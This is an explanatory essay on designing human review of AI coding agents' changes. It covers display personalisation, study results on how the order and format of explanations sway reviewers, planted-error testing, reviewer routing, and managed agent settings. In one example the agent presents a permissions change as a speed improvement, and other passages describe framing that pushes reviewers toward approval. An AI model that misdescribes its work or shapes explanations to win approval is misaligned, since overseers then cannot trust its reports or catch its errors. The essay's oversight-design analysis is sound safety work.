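People seem to value shared evidence even when they differ in other ways. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI's help and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named those documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. This was their opinion, so it doesn't show that the documents helped them catch errors.

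| Part | Case for sharing | Case for varying | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and order | Colleagues can discuss one screen, and presentation can sway verdicts | People read and navigate differently | Reviewers catch as many planted errors as with the standard view |
| Content and detail | A short version can leave out the flaw | Newcomers need background that experts don't | Every version has the core facts and gives the same reasons |
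| Alert level | A warning can't help someone who has hidden it | Extra alerts can cover a person's weak spot | Nobody can turn off a minimum alert, and the team tracks how often people dismiss the extra ones |
| Acceptance test | Approval means the same thing whoever reviews | A reviewer may see a danger the test leaves out | Reviewers can raise extra objections but can't waive a condition |
| Choice of tool | The company has fewer tools to test, and auditors can repeat the work | Different tools have different blind spots | Every tool gives access to all the evidence, and a second reviewer uses another tool on a sample |

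For alerts and the acceptance test, personal changes can only make the review stricter. An extra objection from a stricter review usually only delays a code change, but it can hurt a loan applicant who meets every condition. The bank should therefore have Ben refer such cases to a colleague instead of rejecting them himself.

Extra alerts can also add to approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking so they could avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. An extra alert for Chloe should therefore be rare and describe how the change would affect people's access.

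### The same facts can lead to different verdicts

The mixed design assumes that people who see the same facts in different forms will reach much the same verdicts. Several studies cast doubt on this.

Even the order of files can affect whether reviewers find a bug. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change to five files, two of which contained a planted bug. The odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of the developers would find the bug in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position had no effect on whether developers found the other bug.

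*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 past code changes. It found that 56.7% of files listed first later appeared in bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. The difference is modest, and reviewers' attention may not be the cause. Review software usually sorts files alphabetically, so later files may contain different kinds of code, and only large changes have a thirtieth file.

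In an earlier survey by the same team, 66% of reviewers wanted to customize the order of files. This may be one of the safer things to personalize, because if Ana, Ben and Chloe all have to approve a risky change and each starts with a different file, no file comes last for everyone.

The format of an explanation may have a larger effect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Some got no explanation, while others were shown which facts most influenced the AI's prediction, through highlighting, a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds that they switched to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference.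 Someone who would switch 40% of the time without an explanation would switch about 81% of the time with text.

These estimates are very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 21.7 for text. The researchers also tested text and charts in a second round with a different AI, which may explain part of the gap. The figure of 6.5 applies to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies odds only about 1.8 times as high.

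Comparing text with charts avoids the problem of the different AIs. People with AI experience switched to wrong advice 59.0% of the time when they saw charts and 36.9% when they saw text. People without experience switched most often when they saw text, at 73.3%. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. If they are real, the safest format depends on a person's experience, and a company could assign formats on that basis, but it shouldn't assume people will choose the safest one themselves.

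Reviewers may prefer the formats that persuade them most. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) strongly favored ordinary-language explanations over highlighted words, and often mentioned how persuasive the ordinary-language explanations were.

The amount of detail a tool shows can also affect decisions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience accepted or rejected real code changes. They followed the AI's recommendation 67% of the time when it came alone, 89% when it came with a list of comments, and 77% when it also came with detailed explanations of specific lines. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant. Participants said they trusted the most detailed version most, although they followed the version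 with only the list of comments more often.

The AI's advice in that experiment was always right, so following it less often meant making more mistakes. If the advice were wrong, reviewers might do better with the detailed version because it gives them more to dispute. Gao and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the most suitable level of detail depended on role or experience, though a sample of 34 could easily miss such a pattern.

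Other studies found weaker effects or none. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of identical facts about an agent's actions. People wrongly approved 32.5% of the forbidden actions when the display listed events in order of time, and 24.2% when it grouped the relevant events. With only 20 people per display, the difference could be due to chance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people liked the explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation changed how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

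The evidence is strong enough that a company shouldn't treat form as harmless, but too weak to show which form is best. The company should test each view before reviewers can choose it. The test should include sound changes as well as planted errors, because a view that makes people reject everything would pass a test made up only of errors.

Such testing takes many judgments. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of planted errors with either of two views. The company would need about 360 judgments of planted errors with each view to have an 80% chance of showing that the miss rates differ by less than 10 points. If reviewers could combine three formats, three orders and three levels of detail, testing all 27 combinations separately would take about 9,720 judgments. Offering two or three complete views is therefore much more practical than letting reviewers combine the settings themselves.

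The tests should measure accuracy and confidence as well as speed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. With it, the participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

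### Safeguards and their costs

The company should first log each reviewer's settings with every verdict. Storage is cheap, but many teams would also have to start recording what their agents do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

Every personal screen also needs a button that opens the standard view, so that a reviewer can check what her own version leaves out and see the same page as a colleague. The company has to maintain both views. It also can't rely on people to press the button, so every view has to include the core facts. Spillner's participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

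The agent shouldn't control how the tool presents its work. It can describe its change, but separate software should extract the core facts from the code and choose the layout. The agent should also have no access to the reviewers' profiles. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that the framing of AI-written explanations shifted consumers' choices, and that their length didn't account for the effect. Separate software costs money and makes its own mistakes. It may also miss information the agent has, so reviewers should see the agent's account too, clearly labeled.

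The company should plant errors in the work that reviewers judge. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87% didn't follow it, yet participants did about as well on the real task as people in an earlier lab study. The hidden instruction mostly measured whether participants read the explanation on an easy case where the AI agreed with them.

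Planted errors take time and carry some risk. If each review takes 20 minutes, 80 reviews take one person about 27 hours. Someone also has to write realistic errors and make sure none goes live when a reviewer approves it.

The company should assign changes at random among qualified reviewers. This makes it harder for an agent to wait for a particular person, and it lets the company compare reviewers on similar work. However, some changes will go to someone who knows that part of the code less well.

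Finally, a second reviewer should check a random sample of changes with a different tool, without seeing the first verdict. If the team approves 200 changes a month, rechecking 10% of them would take almost seven hours. If 2% of the approved changes contain a flaw, the sample will include a flawed change only about once every two and a half months. Second reviews can reveal over time that a tool has a blind spot, but they won't catch most of the flaws the first reviewer missed.

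This is close monitoring of employees. The company will know what each reviewer looks at, how long she takes and what she misses. Reviewers who expect their manager to use this against them may reject sound changes to protect their scores, or focus on spotting the planted errors. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, limit who can see individual results, delete those results after a fixed period and keep them out of pay decisions. Even then, some reviewers will reasonably dislike being monitored. A company that only needs to compare two displays can collect results for the whole team instead of scoring individuals.

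### Giving reviewers different authority

Another option is to give everyone the same display and personalize which decisions each overseer makes. If Ana reliably catches permission errors and Chloe doesn't, permission changes can go to Ana. The acceptance test stays the same, and there is no need to work out which display suits Chloe.

Computer scientists study a related problem called *learning to defer*, in which a system decides when to handle a case itself and when to pass it to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers versions with several experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes an existing method that assigns cases using earlier estimates of each expert's error, within limits on each person's workload. These limits matter for a small team because if Ana gets every permission change, she may become tired or rushed and lose her advantage over the other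 overseers.

Estimating how often each reviewer misses errors takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reviewer who misses 40% of permission errors from one who misses 20%, the company needs to plant about 80 of these errors for each reviewer. At one a week, that takes more than a year and a half, and it covers only one kind of error.

With less data, the company would probably be rewarding luck. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all miss 30% of permission errors in the long run, and each is tested on ten planted ones. Their best and worst scores will still differ by about 24 percentage points on average.

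The company can reduce this problem by pulling each person's score toward the team's average:

adjusted miss rate = (errors missed + 20 × team miss rate) / (errors planted + 20)

If Chloe misses five of ten errors and the team's rate is 30%, her adjusted rate is (5 + 6) / (10 + 20), or about 37%, instead of 50%. If she misses 40 of 80, her adjusted rate is 46%. The number 20 suits a team whose long-run miss rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If reviewers differ less than that, the number should be higher.

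Authority can also make a mistaken judgment permanent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* notes that a system of this kind gets feedback only on cases that a person reviews. If Chloe no longer sees permission changes, she can't show that she has improved, and she gets less practice. The company should keep sending her some permission changes, including some with planted errors, and have Ana review them too.

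The company should assign changes to reviewers according to the code they affect, not the agent's description of them. The change that stores permissions would not have reached the permissions expert if the system had relied on the agent's description, because the agent presented it as a speed improvement.

### Examples from aviation and coding agents

Aviation guidance already combines adjustable explanations with fixed requirements. In a concept paper on machine learning (covered by the aviation news outlet AIN in March 2024), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says that where a system allows customization, users should be able to adjust how detailed its explanations are and ask for more. But the developer must ensure that the explanations are valid, and the system must inform users about unsafe operating conditions. If the system adjusts the detail itself, it must stay within limits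 the designer has set.

EASA also considers it fundamental that two pilots in one cockpit use the same data sources, which resembles the rule that reviewers share their evidence. Its advice on trust is less convincing for overseers. It suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who don't may ask for more, but an overseer who trusts the system too much may be the one who most needs the detail.

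The paper offers guidance and doesn't test whether adjustable explanations help pilots catch errors. More formal rules may follow, since EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened the first of two stages in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

In Claude Code, a coding agent that companies can use now, the organization's managed settings override personal ones, but Anthropic's *Managed settings* lists a few exceptions in which a stricter personal setting still applies. For example, if the organization caps how much effort the agent can put into a task, a programmer can lower the cap but not raise it.

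Permission rules are harder to get right. By default, Ana can add her own allow rules, which may silence prompts that the organization's policy doesn't specifically require. The company can make the software ignore personal permission rules, but this would also remove Chloe's extra prompts unless the company wrote them into a managed policy for her. Anthropic warns that people with administrator rights on their computer can edit the policy file, and that the policy doesn't cover other tools. The company can use a status command to check which policy source is in force on each reviewer's machine.

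Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar policy file for the coding agent CoCo. Users can't modify it, and it takes precedence over their own settings. But some of its restrictions work only in the command-line version, not in the desktop app. If Ana uses one version and Ben the other, the same file may not give them the same protection.

### What Ana, Ben and Chloe would see

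Suppose the team adopts the mixed design before the agent submits its change. Separate software detects that the new code affects access, so it marks the change as risky and requires all three approvals. It also extracts the core fact that someone who loses access can keep reading files for up to an hour.

Ana reads this in the first of her two sentences. Ben sees the hour marked on his diagram and can open the full log. Chloe gets the standard view with an extra alert about access. Each of them starts with a different file and gives a verdict before seeing the others'.

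The acceptance test requires access to end at once, so none of the reviewers can approve the change. If Ana disagrees with the rule, she can raise it with the person responsible. The log records what each reviewer saw, and an auditor can open any of the three versions later.

A team of three can't run the large tests that would show whether these views are safe, so it should choose from views that the tool's maker has tested on many reviewers, and ask for the miss rates before buying. It can still plant a few errors each month, but should use them to look for problems that affect the whole team, not to rank Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ben's settings should expire after six months, since by then he may no longer need the diagram.

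The greatest remaining danger is that all three screens could omit a core fact because nobody thought to put it on the list. For each risky change, one of the three overseers should therefore read the code before opening any explanation, and they should take turns doing this.
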